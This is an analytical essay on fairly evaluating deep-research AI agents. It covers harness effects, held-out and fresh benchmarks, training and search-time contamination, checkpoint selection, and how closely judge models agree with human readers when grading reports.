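Changing one thing at a time can be misleading when the effect of a harness depends on the model or the benchmark. A crossed design avoids this by testing every model in every harness on every benchmark. Databricks ran a small version of this in which GLM 4.5 Air and its puzzle model each searched while the other took condensed notes. The better searcher added 2 points with the old note-taker and 3 with the new one, so the two effects were almost independent.

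The invented scores below show a case where they are not. Model A's developers normally discard history, and model B's developers normally condense it.

| Benchmark | Model A, condensing | Model A, discarding | Model B, condensing | Model B, discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 40 | 58 | 44 | 50 |
| Reports | 46 | 42 | 40 | 36 |

If each team publishes results from its usual harness, model A leads model B by 58 to 44 on puzzles. Most of that 14-point lead comes from the harness. Model A scores only 2 points higher than model B when results are averaged over both harnesses, while discarding scores 12 points higher than condensing across the two models. On reports, model A scores 6 points higher and discarding scores 4 points lower.

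The harness also changes whether a model looks like a specialist. With condensing, model A trails by 4 points on puzzles and leads by 6 on reports, so we might assume that its developers trained it mainly on reports. With discarding, it leads by 8 on puzzles and 6 on reports, so it looks better at both. Its lead on reports is the same in both harnesses, so we could attribute that lead to the model more safely than either puzzle result.

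We can also measure how much each model benefits from its usual harness:

home advantage = [(A in A's harness + B in B's harness) − (A in B's harness + B in A's harness)] / 2

The home advantage is (58 + 44 − 40 − 50) / 2 = 6 points on puzzles and zero on reports. It could come from training the model in its own harness or from developers adjusting the harness to suit the model. Testing each agent's base model, which has not had the research training, in the same harnesses would help separate these explanations. If the advantage appears only after training, the model probably learned to use its harness.

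Such a test needs many questions. If each score is close to 50% and the results are independent, the home advantage has the same standard error as a single score. With 100 questions, the 95% interval would be about ±10 points, too wide to establish a 6-point advantage. With all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, it would be about ±2.8 points. Comparing the results question by question could narrow the interval further.

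A harness also has several parts, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Two options each for history, tools, search engine and page reader make 16 harnesses. With four models and four benchmarks, that is 256 sets of scores. Starting from one common harness and changing one part at a time requires only five harnesses and 80 sets, but it can miss how the parts affect each other. For example, discarding history may matter less with a better search engine, because the agent finds the answer before its context window fills up. A reasonable compromise would be to change the parts one at a time, then test combinations of those with the largest effects.

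The test should set the same limits on searches and text for every harness, or the scores will partly reflect how much each agent was allowed to use. It should also include each agent's original harness. A common harness tests all the models under the same conditions, but it may put a model that learned to use a particular set of tools at a disadvantage, which is one of the things we want to measure.

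## Held-out tests and leaked answers

Running every agent in the same harness removes one advantage, but the benchmark itself can still favor one of them. A developer could train an agent on 5,000 practice tasks written in the style of a benchmark and graded by its rules. The agent would then have an advantage over agents without this training, even if none of the benchmark's questions were in its training set. A benchmark also stops being a fair test if developers use its scores to choose between versions of an agent, or if the agent can find the answers on the web.

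Whether a benchmark is held out depends on what the agent trained on. In *DAGent* (2026), an agent trains on BrowseComp-Plus and is then tested on two benchmarks it has not seen, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 Chinese tasks. *RODS* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, shows how much earlier training can affect scores. One agent, xLAM-2-8b, had trained on an earlier version of a customer-service benchmark. It scores 57.5% on retail tasks and 40.0% on airline tasks, but only 12.5% on telecom tasks, where the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 22.5%. *RODS* grays out the retail and airline scores as invalid for out-of-distribution comparison.

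### Which benchmarks resemble which agents' training

The table applies the same idea to the three research agents of about 30 billion parameters. It lists which parts of each benchmark resemble an agent's training: the form of the question, the documents (the live web or a stored collection), the tools or the grading criteria. These are judgments based on the developers' descriptions of the training.

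| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | QUEST-30B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | All four | Form, tools, grading | Documents, tools, partly form | Tongyi DeepResearch |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Form, grading | All four | Partly form | OpenResearcher |
| Mind2Web 2 | Documents, tools | Tools | All four | QUEST-30B |
| WideSearch | Documents, tools | Tools | Documents, tools | QUEST-30B |
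| HLE | Documents, tools, grading | Tools, grading | Documents, tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
| GAIA | Documents, tools, grading | Tools, grading | Documents, tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
| DeepResearch Bench | Documents, tools | Tools | All four | QUEST-30B |
| LiveResearchBench | Documents, tools | Tools | Form, documents, tools | QUEST-30B |

Each of four benchmarks resembles one agent's training in all four respects, and that agent has the highest score on it. For example, Tongyi DeepResearch was trained on single-answer questions like those in BrowseComp. QUEST's training tasks use Mind2Web 2's rubric trees and DeepResearch Bench's four headings.

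OpenResearcher's training setup is unusually similar to BrowseComp-Plus. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the web for each of about 6,000 training questions together with its answer. They added the 10,000 documents they found to 15 million ordinary web pages, so the collection contained the evidence, as it does in BrowseComp-Plus. They also indexed both collections with the same embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

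The shared embedding model may not matter much. *KARL* reports that switching its puzzle model to a different search engine of similar quality lowered its BrowseComp-Plus score only from 57.0% to 56.8%. The agents' tools may matter more. Li's team built OpenResearcher to search, open documents and find exact text within them, whereas QUEST's developers treat BrowseComp-Plus as allowing only a search tool. If each team tested its agent with those tools, OpenResearcher's 6.6-point lead over QUEST-30B comes partly from having more of them.

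Li and colleagues also list scores for OpenResearcher's base model, which allow a before-and-after comparison.

| Benchmark | Nemotron-3-Nano with tools | OpenResearcher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 20.8 | 54.8 | +34.0 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 26.3 | +15.7 |
| GAIA | 50.5 | 64.1 | +13.6 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 55.0 | 65.0 | +10.0 |

Training raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus more than twice as much as on any other benchmark. But Nemotron already scored twice as high on BrowseComp-Plus as on BrowseComp before this training, which multiplied both scores by about 2.5. OpenResearcher scores 28.5 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus, the offline benchmark, than on BrowseComp partly because BrowseComp-Plus is easier, so the gap is weaker evidence for an effect of offline training than it first appears.

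### What this means for QUEST's claim

QUEST's developers claim that other open-weight agents fall short on out-of-distribution tasks, which is fair but also applies to QUEST. QUEST-30B leads on Mind2Web 2 and DeepResearch Bench, but it was trained on similar questions and grading, while rivals such as Tongyi DeepResearch were not. On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, which its rivals had trained for more directly, QUEST-30B trails by 6.4 and 6.6 points.

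The strongest evidence in QUEST's favor is its 16.9-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch on WideSearch, because neither agent was trained to fill in large tables and both were trained to use the live web and the tools. QUEST-30B also leads on LiveResearchBench, and its developers did not borrow that benchmark's grading criteria, but this lead is weaker evidence because QUEST was trained to write reports.

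On HLE, however, Tongyi DeepResearch leads QUEST-30B by 8.3 points with the same base model. HLE's exam questions are unlike any of the agents' search puzzles or reports. So QUEST's recipe seems to carry over better to collecting complete sets of facts, but not to every unfamiliar task. QUEST's developers also ran both rivals on WideSearch and LiveResearchBench themselves, so independent tests of those two results would be especially useful.

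### Ways to hold tests out

Testers can make a benchmark unfamiliar in several ways, and each controls a different source of unfairness.

| Method | Controls | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Copied questions and answers | Practice on similar tasks | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Fresh questions | Remembered facts | Familiar question form | Constant rewriting |
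| New subjects | Practice in one field | Differences in language and sources | Specialist writers |
| New answer forms | Practice at one kind of output | Formatting errors that look like research errors | Detailed reference answers |
| Suite fixed before training | Choosing tests after seeing results | Later agents trained for the suite | Waiting, and living with design mistakes |

#### Private questions

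PMBench's 57 questions are about Databricks' internal notes, so other developers can't train on them and no search engine can return the answers. But Databricks also uses PMBench to evaluate its own products, so the benchmark isn't new to the company. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score near 35% could extend about 12 points either way.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes private testing by a trusted third party and warns that testing a model through its company's servers can expose the questions. Open weights largely solve this problem because the tester can run the model locally. However, a research agent still exposes the questions if its harness calls outside services. QUEST, for example, sends its queries to a search company and the pages and notes to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

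#### Fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its construction. The developers take events from databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, then discard famous events and answers that might change. Writers turn the remaining events into questions with several clues. The developers drop a question if a reviewer finds older pages that could replace the recent evidence, or if any of three people can solve it within 30 minutes.

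This takes a lot of work, and the questions soon become less useful because newly published benchmarks end up in training sets. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automates the process with three cooperating agents. One writes questions from the live web, another rejects unreliable or widely known facts, and the third looks for shortcuts. Its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions are therefore easy to replace. However, developers also use language models to write training questions, so the style of an automated benchmark may be very familiar to the agents being tested, even if its facts are new.

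According to *Position* (2026), LiveBench, a general language-model benchmark, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so two agents tested more than six months apart may have been given entirely different questions. A tester who has the older agent's weights can rerun it on the new questions, but can't do this with a commercial system that has since changed.

#### New subjects and new answer forms

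On the Korean questions of *K-BrowseComp*, GLM-5.1 scores 30.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.0% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 12.0%. These scores are far below the usual BrowseComp results for large models, but each model could make only 10 searches per question, so the search limit as well as the new subject could explain the gap. Knowing Korean is apparently not enough to do well, since K-EXAONE, a Korean model with 236 billion parameters, scores 10.3%.

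A test can use familiar sources but require a new form of answer. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks, each an eight-by-eight table. For Chinese electric-car makers, one column might require each company's gross profit per vehicle, which the agent has to calculate from several published figures. Some figures don't exist, and for those the correct entry is "not available". All nine models tested used the same three tools, with a limit of 200 calls and 30 minutes, and the best scored 33.4%.

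In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, only 12–14% of errors come from failing to find information, while over 70% come from calculating incorrectly or misjudging uncertain evidence. An agent trained to find names could therefore do badly even if its searches were excellent. As a control, testers could give the agent all the evidence and ask only for the table. If the agent fails that too, its low score on the full task is weak evidence of how well it searches.

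#### Suites fixed in advance

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selects agents on one benchmark, then compares them on others under a fixed protocol, with standard errors. Databricks' four held-out tasks served a similar purpose, and the joint model's modest gains on them are more informative than its larger gains on the tasks it was trained on. A fixed suite prevents developers from picking favorable tests afterwards, but only for agents they finished before seeing the suite. Once the suite is public, other developers can borrow its rubrics, as QUEST's developers borrowed Mind2Web 2's.

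### How far scores fall on fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp* gives the best measurement in 2026 of how well open-weight models hold up on questions they were not trained for. It tested seven of these models on BrowseComp and on its own fresh questions, using the same harness and averaging the results of four runs.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
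| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | −32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | −30.7 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | −30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | −30.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |

The average drop is 27.8 points. Four closed models fall by a similar average, 29.9 points, so the problem is not limited to open-weight models. The order of the open-weight models changes substantially, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last to second. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.25, but it would be 0.77 without DeepSeek v3.2, so we shouldn't conclude that BrowseComp rankings are useless.

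One possible cause is that the fresh questions are harder. To check, the developers had people try both sets using only web search. The people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the fresh ones, in about the same time. This is good evidence that the sets are equally hard for people, though agents may have particular trouble with some of the new sources, such as databases of software flaws.

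The developers attribute the drop to models no longer being able to rely on memory. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, while every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. An agent that already suspects the answer only has to confirm it, which is much easier than finding it from the clues. But memory doesn't explain the differences between models very well. On BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools, GLM 5.1 scored 23.3%, about half of MiniMax's score, yet its score fell further than MiniMax's on the fresh questions.

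In another experiment, the developers removed all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus but left the search tool. Six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any tools. The developers treat this as a failure, since the models could often answer correctly without searching. Some users might prefer this behavior, because an agent that drops an answer it can't support is also less likely to repeat something false it learned in training.

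These results come from large general models, so they don't show how far the scores of Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher or QUEST would fall. The possibility matters particularly for QUEST-35B because its newer base model raised its scores most on the short-answer benchmarks, where remembered facts help most. Better reasoning could also explain those gains, and fresh questions would help distinguish it from recall.

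### Using up a test by choosing with it

An agent can be overfitted to a benchmark it was never trained on if developers use the benchmark to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose they test 20 checkpoints on the same 100 questions, and each checkpoint has a true score of 50%. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the best one will score about 59% on average. The extra 9 points are luck and will disappear on new questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best score is still inflated by about 7 points.

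The same thing happens when developers choose prompts, tools, context limits or mixtures of training tasks by their test scores, because each choice reveals something about the questions even if nobody reads them. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) argues that, with enough attempts on a fixed set of tasks, automatic tuning can find a version of an agent that scores higher on that set and performs worse elsewhere.

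QUEST's developers ran their smaller experiments on questions from the benchmarks themselves, and they dropped one mid-training exercise that hurt overall performance. If they judged the exercise on those questions, the benchmarks influenced the choice of training recipe and are not strictly held out. The effect is probably small, since they tried far fewer than 20 recipes in their published experiments, but it favors QUEST over its rivals.

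The remedy is to split the benchmark into a validation set, which developers may use as often as they like, and a test set, which they run only once. Databricks' researchers split BrowseComp-Plus this way.

### Two routes for leaked answers

Contamination can happen before a test, when questions or answers enter the training data, or during it, when the agent finds them through search. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates these cases because they need different checks. An agent with clean training data can still search for the answer, and a model that memorized the answer in training can still recall it when the web is blocked.

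#### Before the test

Databricks' researchers took several steps to keep test questions out of their synthetic training data. For biomedical reports, they first deleted exact copies of test questions. They then used an embedding model to find the 20 training questions most similar to each test question, and deleted any that GPT-4o-mini judged to be paraphrases.

For BrowseComp-Plus, *KARL* reports deleting training questions that had the same answer as a validation question, then checking the 10 nearest matches for paraphrases. As described, this filter used the 600 validation questions but not the 230 test questions. The generator was shown sample questions from the validation set, so it was most likely to copy those. But it also started from documents drawn from the whole collection, so it could have built a training question around the same page as a test question.

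A filter that catches every paraphrase still misses questions that share evidence. "In which town did the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* live for decades?" is not a paraphrase of the question about his architect, but an agent trained on it would already have learned the middle step. Developers would have to compare the questions' chains of facts and source pages as well as their wording to catch this overlap.

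QUEST's training tasks start from trending search terms, so accidental copies of benchmark questions seem unlikely. QUEST also excludes records of benchmark runs from the data used to train the model to condense histories, because the model could otherwise have trained on material from its own tests.

#### During the test

Anthropic found in March 2026 that answers to BrowseComp questions can reach a model during the test.

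In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguish between search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question's wording or source, and pages that contain both question and answer. Only pages with both question and answer consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time before it found such a page and 79% at the next step.

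The agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 MedMCQA questions, nearly a quarter. It got about 95% of these right, compared with 84% of the questions for which its searches returned only links to benchmark-related sites. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.6 points to its total score of 87.3%.

Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 HLE questions. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score when no benchmark-related links appeared, 20.8%. But they detected explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, and those answers could add at most 2 points. The other 2 points may come from differences between the questions.

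A high leak rate doesn't necessarily mean that scores are highly inflated. Google's Gemini research agent visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but web search raised its score only from 97% to 99%. Inflation is a greater risk when a model scores low without search and the answers are easy to find, which could easily be true of a small research agent tested on an old set of hard puzzles.

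Blocking sites that host a benchmark only keeps the agent away from known copies. Limiting its searches to a stored collection of pages is safer, and complete logs of queries and pages let others look for leaks later. Testers can also plant a wrong answer. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* compares runs in which the agent receives the correct value with runs in which it receives a matched incorrect one. If the agent's answer matches the value it was given in both cases, it is copying without checking.

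### A suite held out from every agent

An independent group could compare Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher, QUEST-30B and DR-Tulu2-4B on a suite that none of their developers used. The steps below combine fresh and private material with a new answer format.

1. **Freeze the agents.** The testers download the weights and record each agent's software, settings and helper models. They accept no changes after this date.
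2. **Publish the plan.** Before anyone writes a question, the testers publish the main comparison, the scoring rules, the limits on searches and text, and the rules for repeating failed runs.
3. **Collect 300 sets of documents.** Half come from public records dated after the freeze, and half from archives that have never been online. Each set contains everything needed for its questions, and no two sets cover the same events.
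4. **Write two tasks for each set.** One asks for a short answer. The other asks for a timeline of events with a source for each. The testers search the public training data of QUEST and OpenResearcher for similar timelines and ask the other teams about theirs. If any agent has practiced timelines, they choose another form.
5. **Check the tasks.** People who did not write the tasks solve them with the same search tool. Models outside the comparison try them without tools, and the testers replace any they can answer. Using the compared agents for this step would penalize whichever of them knew the most.
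6. **Run everything offline.** The documents go into a large stored collection with many distracting pages. Each agent runs once in its own harness and once in a common one, and so does its base model. A local model replaces GPT-5-mini in QUEST's harness, and the testers measure the effect of that change on public questions beforehand.
7. **Keep a reserve.** The testers publish the questions, answers and logs, but keep another 100 document sets sealed for agents released later.

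The four agents are built on three base models, because Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST-30B share one. Testing every agent and base model in the relevant harnesses would take 9,000 runs and produce 15 sets of results. If two agents' results differ on 30% of the short-answer questions, 300 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 940 questions, so the group would need to either raise more money or decide in advance to test only for large differences.

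The offline collection is less realistic because the agents don't have to deal with blocked pages or a changing search engine. But nobody outside the test sees the questions, and every agent has access to the same evidence.

The paired tasks are most useful for answering the question about training data. Suppose Tongyi DeepResearch leads QUEST-30B by 5 points on short answers, while QUEST-30B leads by 10 on timelines drawn from the same documents. The subject, the collection and the base model are the same, so they can't explain the 15-point swing. The swing would be good evidence that the two training recipes prepare an agent for different forms of answer. If QUEST-30B led on both tasks, and gained more over the shared base model on both, the results would support its developers' claim of broader ability much more strongly than the existing scores do.

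## How far automatic graders and human readers agree about reports

QUEST-30B's advantage over Tongyi DeepResearch comes mostly from reports, which a judge model scores. If judge models and human readers use different criteria, the report half of the profile could be misleading no matter how many tasks it includes.

Automatic graders are most reliable when each decision is small. Xie and colleagues checked 110 verdicts from the scripts that grade QUEST's objective training tasks, and 108 matched human verdicts. *DRBench* (2025), which tests research for companies, reports that a judge model and people agreed on 91.3% of 264 decisions about whether a finding appeared in the list of correct ones.

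Whole reports are harder to judge, even for people. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts choose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, when coin tosses would have agreed 50% of the time. Kappa is a measure that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

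Agreement here was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was highest for law (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35). The researchers deliberately made the pairs difficult to compare by keeping only the two best reports on each question.

### What a few points mean

DeepResearch Bench scores a report by dividing its weighted total by the sum of that total and the reference report's weighted total.

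| Heading | Weight | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The score is 7/15, or 46.7%. Insight has the largest weight, but raising its mark from 6 to 8 would add only 2.7 percentage points. A report with full marks under every heading would score just 55.6%.

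A few points on this scale can therefore reflect a large difference in marks. Dividing the score by 100 minus the score gives the approximate ratio of a report's total marks to the reference's. Tongyi DeepResearch's 40.5 corresponds to 68% of the reference's marks and QUEST-30B's 45.3 to 83%, so a lead of 4.8 points means a total about 22% higher. On GAIA, 4.8 points would mean five more correct answers out of 103. A simple average across benchmarks treats these two 4.8-point differences as equal.

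Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute scores. But the proportional differences also depend on how the judge assigns scores, so a report with 83% of another report's score isn't necessarily 83% as useful.

### Why graders use a reference report

Judge models tend to score reports too highly when they have no reference for comparison, as happened in QUEST's first attempt at scoring reports one at a time. Du and colleagues found that removing the reference from their method lowered its agreement with experts from 71.3% to 66.6% of comparisons.

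QUEST's other early method recorded only a win, tie or loss against the reference. It had the opposite problem, with scores collapsing toward zero. Reports that earn 7 and 4 against the reference's 8 would both count as losses under this method, but with continuous marks they score 46.7% and 33.3%.

When QUEST's judge scored reports one at a time, it could mark each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and this three-level scale may have been part of the problem. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, compared judge models with people on 2,593 criteria written by experts. Agreement, measured by macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts), was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also choose "partially satisfied". Some of that difference arises because a third option makes a match by chance less likely.

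Agreement also depends on how the criteria are worded. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the criteria, yes-or-no agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. Adding short examples to the experts' own wording raised agreement slightly. The drop is a concern for DeepResearch Bench and QUEST, where a language model writes the detailed criteria.

### Changing the judge

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Xie and colleagues took three reports on each of 45 tasks and ranked them with two judge models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

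tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Three reports, A, B and C, make three pairs. If one judge ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, the judges disagree only about B and C, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If the second judge instead ranks them C, A, B, the judges agree only about A and B, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

| Pairs in opposite orders | Tau | Tasks |
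|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28 (62.2%) |
| 1 | 0.33 | 12 (26.7%) |
| 2 | −0.33 | 5 (11.1%) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |

The mean Kendall's tau is 0.674, meaning the judges agreed on 113 of 135 pairs, or 84%. Two random rankings of three reports would match completely only one time in six. Xie and colleagues found that the disagreements mostly involved reports with close scores. But the experiment tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the judge that supplied QUEST's training reward, so it provides little evidence about the larger models that grade the published benchmark.

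The same two judges also labeled 500 citations as supported, unsupported or unknown, and agreed on 91.8%. Most disagreements involved pages that would not load or sources that supported only part of a claim. The 91.8% may overstate the judges' reliability if most citations have the same label, because they would then often agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a judge with 84.9% raw agreement on one benchmark but a kappa of only 0.51. If both of Xie and colleagues' judges had labeled 80% of citations as supported and split the rest evenly between the other two labels, kappa would be 0.76.

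Xie and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between the judges' citation scores for whole systems, but they compared only three systems. Two sets of three random numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time.

Changing the judge can shift every score without changing the ranking much. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents in scientists' own workspaces, compares 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts from a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge. The judges agreed on 92.8%, but DeepSeek passed 82.1% of the items and Qwen 88.0%, so an agent could gain about six points from the more lenient judge. Their rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.96.

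### Judge models compared with experts

Two judge models can agree and both be wrong, so we also need to compare their judgments with those of human readers. The table gives the share of report pairs for which the judge model and the human readers preferred the same report.

| Study | Reports compared | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four agents on 50 Chinese tasks | 71.3% | 68.4% |
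| Lv and colleagues | Two good reports per question, GPT-5 as judge | 60% | 71.4% |
| *DEER* | 45 expert reports, average of five judges | 84% | 79% |

Agreement rates depend heavily on how close the reports are in quality. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an automatic method matched 86% of human preferences on 80 pairs of reports, with ties allowed. The pairs included some reports that the method itself had given very different scores, and these should be easier to tell apart than Lv and colleagues' pairs.

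A judge can match experts more often than they match each other because each expert has some personal tastes that the others don't share. Lv and colleagues nevertheless treat the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical limit for any judge. That would be right if experts disagreed only about pairs so close that each expert was in effect guessing. But if each expert departed at random from a shared view on 17% of pairs, a judge that always gave the shared view would match the majority 92% of the time. GPT-5's 60% agreement with the experts could therefore be close to the limit or far below it.

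*DEER* also compares the judges' scores with the experts' scores. When the judges were simply told to rate the report, the average correlation was 0.63. Dividing the task into many detailed criteria barely changed this (0.64) and made the five judges agree less with one another. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the judges were also given experts' notes on what a sound report on each topic should contain. The correlation between experts was 0.81. Knowledge of the subject apparently helped the judges more than finer criteria did. DeepResearch Bench supplies a reference report but no expert notes of this kind.

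#### Ranking agents and ranking reports

Automatic graders agree with experts much more closely when scores are averaged over many tasks. Du and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between their method's average scores for four agents and the experts' average scores. Within single tasks, the correlation was only about 0.60, even after they dropped the 13 tasks on which experts agreed least. A basic prompt with no criteria also reached 0.989 across the four agents, but it matched experts' preferences only 58.9% of the time. Almost any grader can rank four agents of clearly different quality, so a high correlation across them is little evidence that a grader can reliably rank QUEST-30B and DR Tulu, which are 0.2 points apart on DeepResearch Bench.

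Studies with more agents give mixed results. In *LifeSearch*, people and the automatic rubric ranked seven systems almost identically, with a tau of 0.81 and the same top four. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares experts' rankings of six systems with those from an automatic test of long scientific answers. The experts ranked OpenAI's agent third and Elicit, a research assistant, fifth, while the automatic test ranked them fifth and second. Tau, calculated from the two full rankings, is only 0.47.

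Lv and colleagues' training experiment suggests that DeepResearch Bench scores partly reflect what people like. They trained a model to write rubrics that agreed with the experts' choices, and its rubrics predicted 65.7% of preferences on new questions, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5. Tongyi DeepResearch then scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench when trained with the learned rubrics as the reward, and 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's.

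### A blind ranking that includes QUEST

Xie and colleagues also asked people to compare QUEST with other agents. Four annotators ranked reports from four agents on the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks. The reports appeared in random order, and the annotators did not know which agent had written which report.

| Agent | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.83 |
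| Google's research agent (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

QUEST ranks above Tongyi DeepResearch both on the benchmark and with human readers. On the benchmark, QUEST-35B leads by 48.2 to 40.5. In the human rankings, Tongyi DeepResearch's average rank was 3.79 out of 4. If there were no ties, it came last, and therefore below QUEST, at least 79% of the time.

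QUEST's position relative to Google's agent is less certain, because with one ranking per task, a difference of 0.20 between two agents of similar quality could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's lead of 0.46 over QUEST probably isn't. QUEST-35B's benchmark score is slightly higher than that of OpenAI's agent (48.2 to 47.0), but OpenAI's score comes from an older version of its agent, so the two results don't conflict.

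The ranking doesn't include OpenResearcher or DR Tulu, and it doesn't compare QUEST-30B with QUEST-35B. If the QUEST reports came from QUEST-35B, comparing Tongyi DeepResearch with QUEST-30B would be a fairer test of the training recipe.

Four annotators are also too few to represent readers in general. They ranked the reports on the benchmark's own four criteria, so the study tests whether people who apply those criteria agree with the judge. A doctor who cared mainly about accurate citations, or a manager who wanted a two-page report, might rank the same reports differently. The study also covered only one benchmark, so it can't show whether people would prefer QUEST's reports on LiveResearchBench, where its lead is larger.

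### Do longer reports score better?

Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between report length and score for the Google and OpenAI agents, of about 0.24 to 0.28, which means length accounts for only 6 to 8% of the variation in each agent's scores. The correlation was weaker for Perplexity's agent, which wrote the shortest reports.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that longer reports may score higher because they contain more of the required information, or because judges favor length even when they are supposed to check a specific fact. Some topics may also have more good sources, which would make a report both longer and better. Sharma and colleagues propose varying the length while keeping the information the same.

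*AISE-Bench* (2026), a test of academic research, uses 173 pairs of answers of similar length. Its three automatic judges scored 0.72 to 0.77 on a measure of agreement with people, where guessing would give 0.5, so they were responding to something besides length. The test doesn't show how they would score a padded report against a short one.

Wu and colleagues tested automatic grading on 119 controlled revisions of reports, after people had confirmed how each revision changed the quality. Their combined method, which scores reports individually and also compares them directly, recognized the changes with a macro-F1 of 64.2%. Individual scoring alone reached 37.8%, not far above what guessing among three verdicts might give. A tester could apply the same design to length by adding repetition but no facts to a QUEST report, then asking both people and the automatic judge which version is better.

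### Failures that a quality score can miss

A polished report can contain invented material. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts helped refine them. The table gives the six most common types.

| Stage | Type of failure | Share of all failures |
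|---|---|---|
| Writing | Invented content that looks professional | 19.0% |
| Searching | Too little outside information | 16.3% |
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| Writing | Departures from the requested content or format | 10.7% |
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the request | 10.6% |
| Searching | Failure to verify important facts | 8.7% |

Invented methods and references can make a report look more rigorous to a judge that doesn't open the sources. DeepResearch Bench's quality score has this weakness. Du and colleagues' software cleans up the citations before the judge reads the report. The results of checking the cited pages go into a separate score.

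An agent's quality and citation scores can be far apart. The OPPO team rewrote the benchmark's 100 tasks with more detailed requirements to create a new benchmark, FINDER. On FINDER, Perplexity's agent scored 41.6 for quality, but the cited pages supported only 5.3% of its citations. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 46.3 for quality, with 66.0% of its citations supported.

### Do report benchmarks rank the same agents alike?

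The same reports can rank differently depending on how they are graded. FINDER also has 419 checklist items, such as specific points that a report must cover. Among the OPPO team's 13 published sets of results, Tongyi DeepResearch came last for quality, at 30.1, but second on the checklist, with 67.5% of items passed. Across all 13, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.32, which rises to 0.62 without Tongyi DeepResearch. Its reports seem to have included much of what the checklist required, but without the depth needed for a high quality score. The annotators in QUEST's blind ranking, who also had to consider insight and readability, usually placed Tongyi DeepResearch last.

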